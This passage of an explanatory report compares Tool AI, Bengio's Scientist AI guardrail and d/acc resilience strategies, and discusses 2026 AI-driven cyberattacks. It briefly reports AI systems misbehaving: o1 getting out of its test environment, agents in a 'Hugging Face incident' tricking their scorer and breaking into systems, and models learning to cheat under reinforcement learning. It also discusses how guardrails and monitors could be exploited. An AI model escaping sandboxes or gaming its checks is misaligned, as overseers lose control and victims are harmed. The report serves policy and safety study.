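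The company must also decide how to limit its tool. It could use a general model without the ability to place orders, but a customer could easily connect that model to ordering software, so the agency might refuse to call it passive. A model trained only on chemistry would have a much better claim to a safe harbour, because adding a short program would not make it general. The rules may therefore favour narrow systems over the general assistants that most people use today.

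Aguirre developed the plan further in *A Better Path for AI*, an essay series published in May 2026. Donline (2026), a supporter's blog, describes the plan's liability rules as a way to give controllable tools a market advantage over autonomous agents. The show notes to the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* add limits on access and guardrails outside the model.

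### What people would gain and lose

Aguirre argues that tools can provide almost everything people want from AGI. He says medicine already has millions of talented researchers, and better tools would help them more than a data centre full of digital geniuses would.

Narrow systems have a strong record in science. AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and according to Aguirre the system used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. In January 2025, researchers including David Baker, who shared that prize, reported that proteins they had designed with narrow AI protected mice from lethal snake toxins. A month later, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began regularly running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. It reported that the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy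 per forecast.

More general systems have also advanced quickly. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses general language models to write and revise programs, and an automatic scorer to select the best. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. The same month, the non-profit FutureHouse reported that its agents had identified an existing eye drug as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. The agents proposed the experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. By 2026 general models had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

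These results weaken Aguirre's claim in mathematics and computing, where narrow systems have not kept up. They are weaker evidence that AI must act in the world on its own. A mathematician can ask a model for a proof and check it with other software, without giving the model access to anything else. Whether Aguirre's rules would allow this depends on what a regulator counts as a many-step task. The model is in Tier 3 if hours of reasoning count as autonomy, but if only actions in the world count, it could stay in Tier 2 and people would keep most of the benefit.

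In medicine the difference may be smaller, because trials on patients take years whoever designs the drug. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test. A tool that halves the design time reduces the total from ten years to nine, and an agent that designs the drug instantly reduces it to eight. The agent could be worth much more if it also chose better candidates, since about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail.

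Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He replies that a catastrophe would be irreversible, while people could still build AGI later if they learn to do it safely. This argument holds for humanity as a whole, but not for people who die of a disease in the meantime.

Tool AI might be better for workers than AGI. Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues in which wages rise as machines take over parts of jobs, then collapse once machines can replace people entirely. *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026), an article in *Nature*, also calls for building AI that amplifies human expertise instead of racing to replace people.

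Aguirre still expects AI tools to displace many workers, make fraud easier and produce more addictive media. He also wants strong restrictions on publishing powerful models, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. These restrictions would leave the best tools with a few companies or governments, so he proposes publicly owned AI and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. His answer to whether society can manage powerful tools is "maybe".

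### The AI Pathways project

*AI Pathways*, which the non-profit Foresight Institute launched in August 2025, describes what such a future might look like. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote one scenario about Tool AI and one about d/acc, which favours decentralised and defensive technologies. They interviewed experts and revised the drafts over several rounds of comments. The 13 contributors to the Tool AI scenario include Aguirre, Korinek and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the institute says none of them necessarily endorses the result. Petrini and Erkers present the scenarios as plausible under certain conditions and do not predict that either will happen.

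In the Tool AI scenario, which looks ahead to 2035, developers scale up advanced systems, many of them narrow, that speed up science without replacing human judgement. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. The institute turned key milestones into questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, where people can submit forecasts until 2030.

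The scenario leaves some problems unsolved, including poverty. Erkers also discusses trade-offs between safety and speed in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025).

Another difficulty is that people may not accept a world without AGI for long. The scenario reports that nearly every expert interviewed preferred Tool AI "at least for the near term". A member of the project said the experts mostly saw it as an interim solution that would give society time to prepare for AGI. The Foresight Institute chose these experts to help develop the scenario, so their preference is weak evidence of what experts in general think. A reader of the institute's announcement found the preference surprising, because only one of 39 respondents to the reader's own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had chosen a ban on AI agents. However, respondents could have preferred tools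 without wanting a law against agents.

### Why agents may win

Around 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and leaves the driving to the user. The best-known objection to Tool AI also predates today's language models. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen replies that people want to reach their destination and that directions are only a substitute.

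Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up most of the time. Suppose an AI works on a design for nine hours and an engineer reviews it for one. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the total falls from ten hours to about 65 minutes, 60 of which are the engineer's review. Dropping the review would now make the process 12 times faster, so the AI's owner gains more by removing the person as the AI improves.

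The person may also stop being useful. Gwern writes that by about 2007, games of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs, were increasingly decided by human mistakes. A reviewer who rarely finds an error may also approve everything without looking.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem. It can also do anything a tool can by only giving answers, so with enough training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Kaplan's figures on how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's capability support part of this argument, but people can still use a model trained this way as a tool.

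Buyers have mostly behaved as Gwern expected. The investor Tomasz Tunguz cites an Anthropic report that businesses hand over whole tasks in 77% of their use of Claude. Some of those tasks, such as translating a document, do not need an agent. But consumers can now also buy personal agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases for them.

Developers may also be unable to keep a strong model tool-like. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective makes it behave more like an agent. It cites a test in which o1 got out of its test environment to fix a problem that was blocking its task. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool asked for the best plan to reach a goal may recommend carrying out the plan itself, because it is the most capable resource its owner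 has.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* even considers speeding up agents and slowing down tools, so that agents arrive before powerful planning tools exist for them to use. Agents have since arrived, so the idea is out of date. But if a law suppressed agents for ten years while tools kept improving, repealing it would immediately recreate the problem.

### Whether law can protect tools

Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain. This concession is compatible with Aguirre's plan, which is designed to change what agents cost. Even if the best agent is always more capable than the best tool, it could still be a worse product once its developer has to pay for the harm it does.

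Developers can also build systems that fall between a pure tool and a fully independent agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that they can set autonomy separately from capability, and describes five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A law could apply strict liability only to the one or two most autonomous levels. An approver who has stopped reading would be a weak safeguard, so regulators would have to check that users were reviewing what they approved.

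Designers and developers in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) were more comfortable with AI when they treated it as a tool and made the decisions themselves. One software engineer explained that someone accountable for a decision needs to be able to stand behind it. Liability would give more people this reason to keep control, particularly in medicine and law, but it would have little influence on a consumer who wants an agent to book a holiday.

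The plan is weakest internationally. One country's liability law would not bind foreign developers who sell elsewhere, and the threat of lawsuits rarely restrains militaries. Gwern cites military drones as a field where competition steadily reduces human control. An international agreement to build only tools would also be harder to verify than a compute cap, because an agent and a tool can run the same model on the same chips. Inspectors would have to examine the software around the model and what the owner allowed the model to do.

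### Whether guarantees are attainable

Aguirre defines a guarantee as a stated probability of an event and a reason to believe it. Testing can supply one for a narrow system with predictable uses, but the number of tests needed grows quickly as the permitted risk falls. To be 95% confident that a system causes serious harm in fewer than one task in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. At ten million tasks a day, a failure rate just under that limit would still mean almost ten failures a day. The tests must also resemble real use, which is hard to achieve with a general model and harder still if the model can recognise a test.

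Formal verification avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a program always has a certain property. It works for small programs. In 2009 researchers finished such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. AI that writes proofs should greatly reduce the labor similar projects require. Engineers could verify a sandbox or an off switch this way, and the Hugging Face incident shows how useful a reliable sandbox would be. A proof about software still depends on assumptions about the hardware and the people who run it.

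Nobody can do the same for a frontier model today. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no person wrote, and "never resists being turned off" has no agreed mathematical definition, because a model could resist by persuading someone not to press the switch. The Future of Life Institute hopes that AI will soon rewrite what neural networks have learned as ordinary programs that people can verify, but nobody has done this for a large language model. Until someone does, requiring proof for Tier 3 amounts to a ban on AGI. The numerical limit for Tier 2 could also keep many general assistants off the market, because their developers could not justify the number.

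## Scientist AI: capable systems without goals of their own

Aguirre would keep AI controllable by giving up some autonomy, generality or intelligence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make today's models possible, thinks a system could be general, highly intelligent and still safe if it had no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and predict events but take no actions of its own.

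They trace the danger of current models to two training methods. Models first learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards results, which can teach a model to cheat if cheating works. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio compares this to rewarding drivers for arriving early while relying on detectors to catch speeding, so the drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there.

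### How it would work

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, in the form of statements about causes and effects. An inference machine then answers questions with probabilities, taking all the plausible theories into account.

Both parts use Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a probability for each theory and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose a hospital has an old database that is either an unused copy or the only record of some patients' treatment. Most old databases there are copies, so that theory starts with the higher probability. Staff then discover that somebody opened this one last week. Updating means multiplying each theory's starting probability by the chance of that evidence if the theory is true, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

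| Theory | Starting probability | Chance that somebody opens it in a given week | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused copy | 95% | 2% | 1.9% | 65.5% |
| Only record | 5% | 20% | 1.0% | 34.5% |

The database is still more likely to be a copy, but anyone who adopted only that theory would ignore a 34.5% chance of being wrong. Ordinary training can produce this kind of overconfidence, because a model that settles on one good explanation scores as well as one that keeps several. Scientist AI would also give simpler theories higher starting probabilities.

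The inference machine would keep no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next. Its developers would also label the training data to separate facts from claims, so that it could learn from what people write without learning to talk or scheme like them. A web page that says a herb cures cancer would enter the data as "this page claimed that the herb cures cancer". The system would consider separately whether the herb works, as one possible explanation of why somebody made the claim.

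### Three uses

As a scientific tool, Scientist AI would propose theories and pick the experiments most likely to tell them apart. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data.

Scientist AI could also help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible. An untrusted agent given that job might write code with hidden back doors. Bengio and colleagues do not permanently rule out superintelligent agents, since people might need one to defend themselves against a rogue system.

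The third use is as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. Suppose an agent that maintains the hospital's computers proposes to delete the old database, and the hospital blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm. Scientist AI estimates that chance at 0.1% if the database is an unused copy and 60% if it is the only record. Weighting these estimates by the probabilities of the two theories gives an overall chance of about 21%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. The agent then proposes to copy the database elsewhere and check the copy before deleting the original. If this reduces the chance of harm under the second theory to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 0.4% and the guardrail lets the agent proceed.

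Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If a hundred independent actions each have a 0.4% chance of causing harm, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them will, so the hospital would also need a limit for the whole sequence. Blocking an action is also safe only when doing nothing is safe, which is often not the case in an intensive care unit.

### Can a strong predictor remain without goals?

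A predictor can influence the world without acting, because people act on its predictions. If a widely trusted system predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it predicts that the bank will survive, the bank may do so. Either prediction could turn out to be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the system gives. A predictor rewarded for long-term accuracy might even learn to make the world more predictable.

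Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. They would also train it on a fixed set of data, so it is never rewarded for what happens after people read its predictions. Those events could enter the training data for a later model, but only as facts to explain.

Commercial pressure could weaken this safeguard. If a company kept redesigning its predictor until customers liked the answers, it would be selecting predictors for the effects of their answers, even if each training run followed the rules.

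Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the idea into a mathematical safety case. They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it raises the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. They then group predictors by how closely they match the ideal Bayesian answers, and prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

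*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when a network's settings are random. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share by. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

The proof takes only a few lines. The hard question is whether *C* and *R* are small, since nobody can calculate either directly. Experiments could show that *R* is too large but could not prove that it is small enough.

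The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that must misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users before it causes a disaster. If one predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network's errors often share a cause. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could make all 10,000 errors for that reason alone.

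They argue that *C* should be small because nothing in the training rewards harm. However, Gwern argues that an agent learns better by choosing what to think about, and this may also apply inside a predictor. Training for accuracy could then favour some internal planning, which can serve a goal. The 2025 paper replies that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer, and that each extra bit of description halves the theory's starting probability, so ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely. But a system that predicts people well already needs detailed models of how they pursue goals, and reusing one of those models might take few extra bits.

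The system would have to explain its answers in statements that people can check, which should make a hidden agenda easier to find. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could still encode beliefs that never appear in its explanations. Their design gives good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than reinforcement learning produces, but the claim that almost none would remain still needs experimental support.

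### Turning the predictor into an agent

A predictor with no goals of its own can still be used to pursue someone else's goals. A short program could turn it into an agent, as it could a chatbot. The program would ask the predictor what an agent would do next to reach some goal, then carry out the answer.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and would use a second copy of Scientist AI to check each answer for danger. That works as long as a responsible organisation runs the system, but a thief who copied the model could leave out that check. They therefore also call for security measures, laws and treaties.

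The safety case does not cover agents that people build on top of the predictor. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, is working on such agents itself, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). It intends to put any planning or tool use into separate code that people can inspect.

### Estimating harm

A guardrail also needs a definition of harm. In the hospital, a lost treatment record clearly counts as harm, but a delayed appointment might not. The 2025 design would consider every plausible interpretation of a safety rule and block an action that was too likely to violate any of them. This protects against loopholes, but it could block so much useful work that the hospital raised the limit on acceptable risk or switched the guardrail off.

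Bengio and colleagues admit that writing a definition of harm that withstands strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that their definition can be imperfect, because training does not push the predictor to exploit the flaws. But the agent that the guardrail checks may try to exploit them, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to trick their scorer.

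This is one reason Bengio says, in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. But intelligence will not help much if the data contain no sign of a danger. The safety case measures risk against the best estimate the data allow, so it does not protect against a hazard that even a perfect reasoner would miss from the same data.

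### LawZero's money and results

LawZero began in Montreal in June 2025 with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. That August, a Gates Foundation grant raised its funding above $35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars, a little over US$200 million. It plans to use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and secure its own computing infrastructure in Canada (LawZero, 2026).

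OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors that month, more than 100 times as much. LawZero may still be able to afford one large training run. At 2025 prices, US$200 million would buy about 6,400 H100 chips, which could perform roughly 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Kaplan disclosed that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations, which suggests that such a run would not be far below the frontier. But buying the chips would leave LawZero nothing for salaries or electricity, and developing a new training method usually takes many failed experiments. The leading companies also keep their most efficient methods secret.

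So far LawZero has published more theory than evidence. One experiment on its research page used existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it to identify the sentence. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a disturbance that some developers use during training. The experiment gives a reason to worry about current systems, because a model might be able to detect that it is in training, but it did not test Scientist AI.

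The safety case leaves experiments to future work, and it specifies what the labelling of training data must achieve but provides no finished method. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the underlying Bayesian methods only on specialised theories short enough for small networks to generate. They expect Scientist AI to need less real-world data than current models because the world model can generate practice examples for the inference machine. For instance, the rules of Go fit on a page, but a program can use them to generate endless games to learn from.

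LawZero may still finish too late, so its original plan included the quicker option of adapting an existing language model into a guardrail while developing the full system. In November 2026 Bengio told CBS News that LawZero had shifted towards shorter-term goals, because the Hugging Face incident and the hacking abilities of Mythos had convinced him that things could go wrong sooner than he had thought. However, an adapted model would have learned by imitating people, which is one of the two methods Bengio blames for hidden goals, whereas the safety case assumes a predictor trained from scratch.

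### Who would adopt it

Bengio argues that people can get the benefits of AI without accepting agents, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Under his plan, LawZero would first demonstrate its method on a small scale to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the frontier models. If that version delivered the benefits people want, governments would find it easier to agree to restrict dangerous agents because they would be giving up less.

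Canada and Germany have promised their money before any such demonstration. Their ministers emphasise national control over AI at least as much as safety. National control is a sound reason to fund LawZero, but a government that wants its own AI industry may be just as happy to fund agents. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, but governments could now become its main source of money.

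Companies have a more direct reason to want the guardrail, since customers will trust an agent with more work if something reliable checks it. But a guardrail that used as much compute as the agent would double the bill, whereas OpenAI's new monitoring added an estimated 20%. A hospital or bank that is liable for its agents' mistakes might pay this, but a company selling cheap personal assistants probably would not. A successful guardrail would also make agents more attractive, so it could increase demand for the agents that Scientist AI is meant to make unnecessary.

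Companies would be harder to persuade to replace agents altogether. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still pursuing agents because they offer the prospect of quick profits and lower costs. A drug company might accept a system that only proposes theories and experiments, since its own scientists already run the laboratory, but a software company that wants finished code has much less reason to accept one.

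Bengio does not expect the technology to be enough. He also wants companies to stop developing more capable systems, which would give LawZero time to catch up. If they carry on, Scientist AI may have to compete with, and guard against, agents several generations ahead of today's.

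## Defensive technology and resilience

A guardrail like Bengio's protects people only from AI agents that misbehave. A broader strategy aims to make society more resilient to attacks from any source. It relies on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first.

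### Why the order matters

Suppose a tool for designing new airborne viruses arrives in 2030, and cheap air filters for every public building arrive in 2032. Someone uses the tool in 2030 and infects 100 people. If each infected person infects 2.5 others about five days later, those 100 infections lead to about 10 million more within two months, long before the filters arrive.

Now suppose a government pays to have the filters in place by 2028, two years before the tool. If the filters prevent 65% of transmission, each infected person infects 0.875 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after about 800 infections.

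Delaying both technologies by five years would only postpone the epidemic. Delaying the tool alone by four years would work as well as having the filters four years earlier, but only if nobody anywhere built the tool sooner. A country can install filters whatever other countries do.

### What d/acc means

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned this idea into a programme called d/acc. He introduced it in November 2023 in *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, a follow-up essay, gives four meanings for the "d":

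- Defensive: the technologies are more useful for protecting people than for attacking them.
- Differential: developers speed up these technologies in particular, rather than all technology.
- Decentralised: protection does not depend on handing more power to a central authority.
- Democratic: no elite decides for everyone else what is true or good.

The programme covers four areas of defence.

| Area | Threat | Examples of defences |
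|---|---|---|
| Biological | A natural or engineered pandemic | Air filters, wastewater monitoring, and vaccines that any modern medical facility can make from published instructions |
| Cyber | People or AI systems break into computers | Software with mathematically proven properties, sandboxes and secure hardware |
| Information | People or AI systems deceive the public | Prediction markets, and Community Notes, which lets users of X add context to misleading posts |
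| Physical | Attacks or disasters cut off essential supplies | Solar panels and batteries |

Buterin argues that each part of the programme needs the others. If people spread power widely but neglect defence, they either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who stays in charge permanently. If they slow technology down everywhere, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gains an advantage.

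Central control has its own dangers. Bostrom has imagined an extreme form of it, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and sound for machines to check. Buterin objects that central institutions are often the source of the risk, and cites the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid spreads through the air.

### Buying time

The criticism Buterin found most convincing came from people who work on AI safety. They said fifty years would be enough to build all these defences, but AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. In 2025 he therefore proposed two ways to gain more time to build them.

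Buterin would start with liability. Users would be liable for harm because they decide how to use an AI, and this would encourage them to choose systems that do what they ask. Companies that develop AI or offer it as a service would share the liability, since many users could not pay for the damage from a disaster. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over to cause a catastrophe. This would give hospitals and data centres a strong reason to improve their security, even against AI from countries whose developers no court can reach. But it would also punish victims, including some that can't afford good security.

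If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of the military. The signatures would authorise every such chip or none, so a government could not exempt its own armed forces.

If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, better methods would offset a 90% cut in computing power in about 1.3 years and a 99% cut in about 2.6 years, unless the chip shortage also slowed research. Buterin calls both measures "temporary stopgaps". He expects that what needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years, so people would have to use the time gained to build defences.

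### The d/acc scenario

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* project includes a scenario of a d/acc world in 2035. In it, people coordinate from the bottom up, using technology that protects their privacy. Communities run microgrids, small power networks that earn money by selling services to the main grid and can disconnect from it during a failure. Local farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture. The most successful projects pay for themselves instead of trying to be completely self-sufficient.

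A reader of the Foresight Institute's announcement doubted some of the economics, saying that batteries are too expensive to store several days' electricity and that growing food under artificial light is inefficient. The scenario also includes "resilience inequality", in which rich communities can afford backup systems that last for days while poorer ones remain vulnerable.

MIRI's agreement would give the United States and China control over advanced AI everywhere. Nobody has that control in the d/acc scenario, so no single official can abuse it or misjudge a danger on everyone's behalf. The drawback is uneven protection, which can put others at risk. A community without backup electricity mostly harms itself, but a disease can spread from wherever protection is weakest, and hackers can use one organisation's computers to attack another.

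### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also favour resilience, but for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will spread gradually through society, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people will remain in control. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative and worry more about people using AI to harm or exploit others.

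Their case against relying on safeguards inside the model starts with the example of phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a criminal, so refusing such requests would block legitimate uses, while fulfilling them would help criminals. Email filters and secure browsers work better because they operate where the attack happens, and they also protect against phishing emails written by people.

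Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that many organisations already know how to build capable models, and that falling costs would force governments to adopt ever harsher controls. If everyone relied on a few companies' models, a flaw in one could affect thousands of products. A leak could also defeat the policy at once.

They concede that some of their proposals, particularly releasing open models and making powerful AI widely available for defence, would make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so releasing open models would be very hard to reverse.

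*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in spring 2026, estimates that publicly available models now trail the best models by a few months at most, and argues that governments should use those months to strengthen defences. It accepts that early access for defenders could help, but calls Anthropic's version "important but insufficient" because schools, hospitals and small government agencies also need protection.

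Narayanan and Kapoor take encouragement from earlier software tools that could find flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could use these tools for free, and defenders benefited because they knew their own systems best. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recall when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they do not expect the next transition to be smooth. They think governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies and businesses to act, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies.

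### Whether defence kept up in 2026

Cybersecurity is the best test of defensive technology so far, because AI has improved both attack and defence. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

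By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed only 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public records about five months into the Glasswing project. Anthropic said it had found 26,153 possible flaws, but its public ledger contained 2,736 of them. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard counted 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells security data, but took these figures from Anthropic's own records.

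Even the higher count is only about 84 repairs a month. In May, Anthropic estimated that it had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software, and maintainers would need almost four years to fix them at that rate. Businesses repaired their own code much faster. Anthropic's customers used one of its public models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, so paying more people to fix flaws may now improve security more than finding new ones.

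It is also unclear how much Mythos itself helped defenders. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws. Its practical advantage in finding new flaws was less certain, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and that spending may account for some of the discoveries. The clearest improvement was therefore in exploiting flaws, the skill attackers need most, although writing an exploit also helps defenders confirm that a flaw is real.

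Epoch AI also describes a more hopeful case, in which Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Well-tested software may eventually have few flaws left.

Attackers can exploit flaws that have already been fixed if people are slow to install updates. They can compare a program before and after an update, see what changed, and attack computers that still run the old version. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that in November Google found a system doing this without a human approving each attack.

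*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that began on 31 August, when one person directed a few hundred AI agents at PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents exploited two flaws that had been public for four days and broke into their first victim less than four hours after starting. They compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap open model, so keeping the best American models away from attackers would not have stopped the campaign.

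Ordinary defences still helped. The attacker gained administrator control over the networks of only 12 identified organisations, and a firewall stopped at least one attempt, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026) cites an estimate that the average time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to finish installing patches, up from 32. At those speeds, a typical organisation is exposed for about six weeks, and would still be exposed for almost three if it patched twice as fast.

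Some security specialists therefore recommend limiting the damage from a break-in, for example by giving each program and account only the access it needs. Quicker responses would help too. Infosecurity Magazine reports that when AI agents attacked a Dutch security institute in September, it took 19 minutes to detect the attack but 19 hours to start responding.

### Threats without a ready defence

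Biological defence is harder than software defence. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine takes months to develop, manufacture and distribute. Air filters would not stop a disease that spreads through food or insects.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. This is a strong reply, but these measures also limit who can obtain dangerous materials, so biological resilience relies partly on the kind of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose for AI.

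Open models make every defender's job harder, because criminals can use them without a company watching. They also give schools and small businesses tools they might not otherwise afford. The PaperCut campaign supports both sides of the argument over restricting open models, since it shows that they are already dangerous and that restricting only the most advanced ones would not remove the danger.

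An uncontrolled superintelligence is the most serious problem for this strategy, because it might invent a form of attack that nobody had prepared for. Defenders usually learn from earlier attacks, but they might not recover from this one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations would not trust an AI with important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident were still in testing, and nobody had trusted them with the systems they broke into.

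Better monitoring would have helped in that case. Strong defences make it harder for an AI to cause a disaster, and may be enough against systems somewhat more capable than today's. Nobody can show that they would be enough against superintelligence, so Buterin wants the option of a pause.

### Acting without a treaty

Most of this work can start without an agreement between rivals. A city that cleans the air in its schools protects its residents from ordinary infections, even if no engineered virus appears. A bank that secures its computers does not fall behind in the race to build AI. Defence may also make it easier for rivals to agree on restraint. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states are more willing to pause when winning the race brings less of an advantage over the loser, and a country that can withstand cyberattacks has less to fear from a rival's lead.

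The main obstacle is that people who pay for a defence often cannot charge everyone who benefits. 80,000 Hours mentions a programme for defensive start-ups at the company Entrepreneur First, inspired by Buterin's first essay. But investors have little reason to fund a free vaccine design or repairs to free software, and Buterin wants new ways to fund such public goods. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, an essay on LessWrong, doubts that a shared culture can keep developers committed to defensive technology for generations if their incentives favour other work.

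The hardware pause is different because one country cannot switch off another's chips. Governments would have to agree to install the mechanism long before they needed it, so d/acc also depends on international cooperation if superintelligence arrives before the defences are ready.

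## What a change of course requires politically

Cities and companies can build defences on their own, but most strategies for changing the course of AI require a national government to act, and a lasting halt requires at least two governments. Enough voters and leaders must believe the danger is real. Supporters of a change must have more political influence than those who would lose by it, and some institution must have the power and staff to carry it out. Any strategy meant to bind Chinese developers also requires China's agreement.

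### What the American public wants

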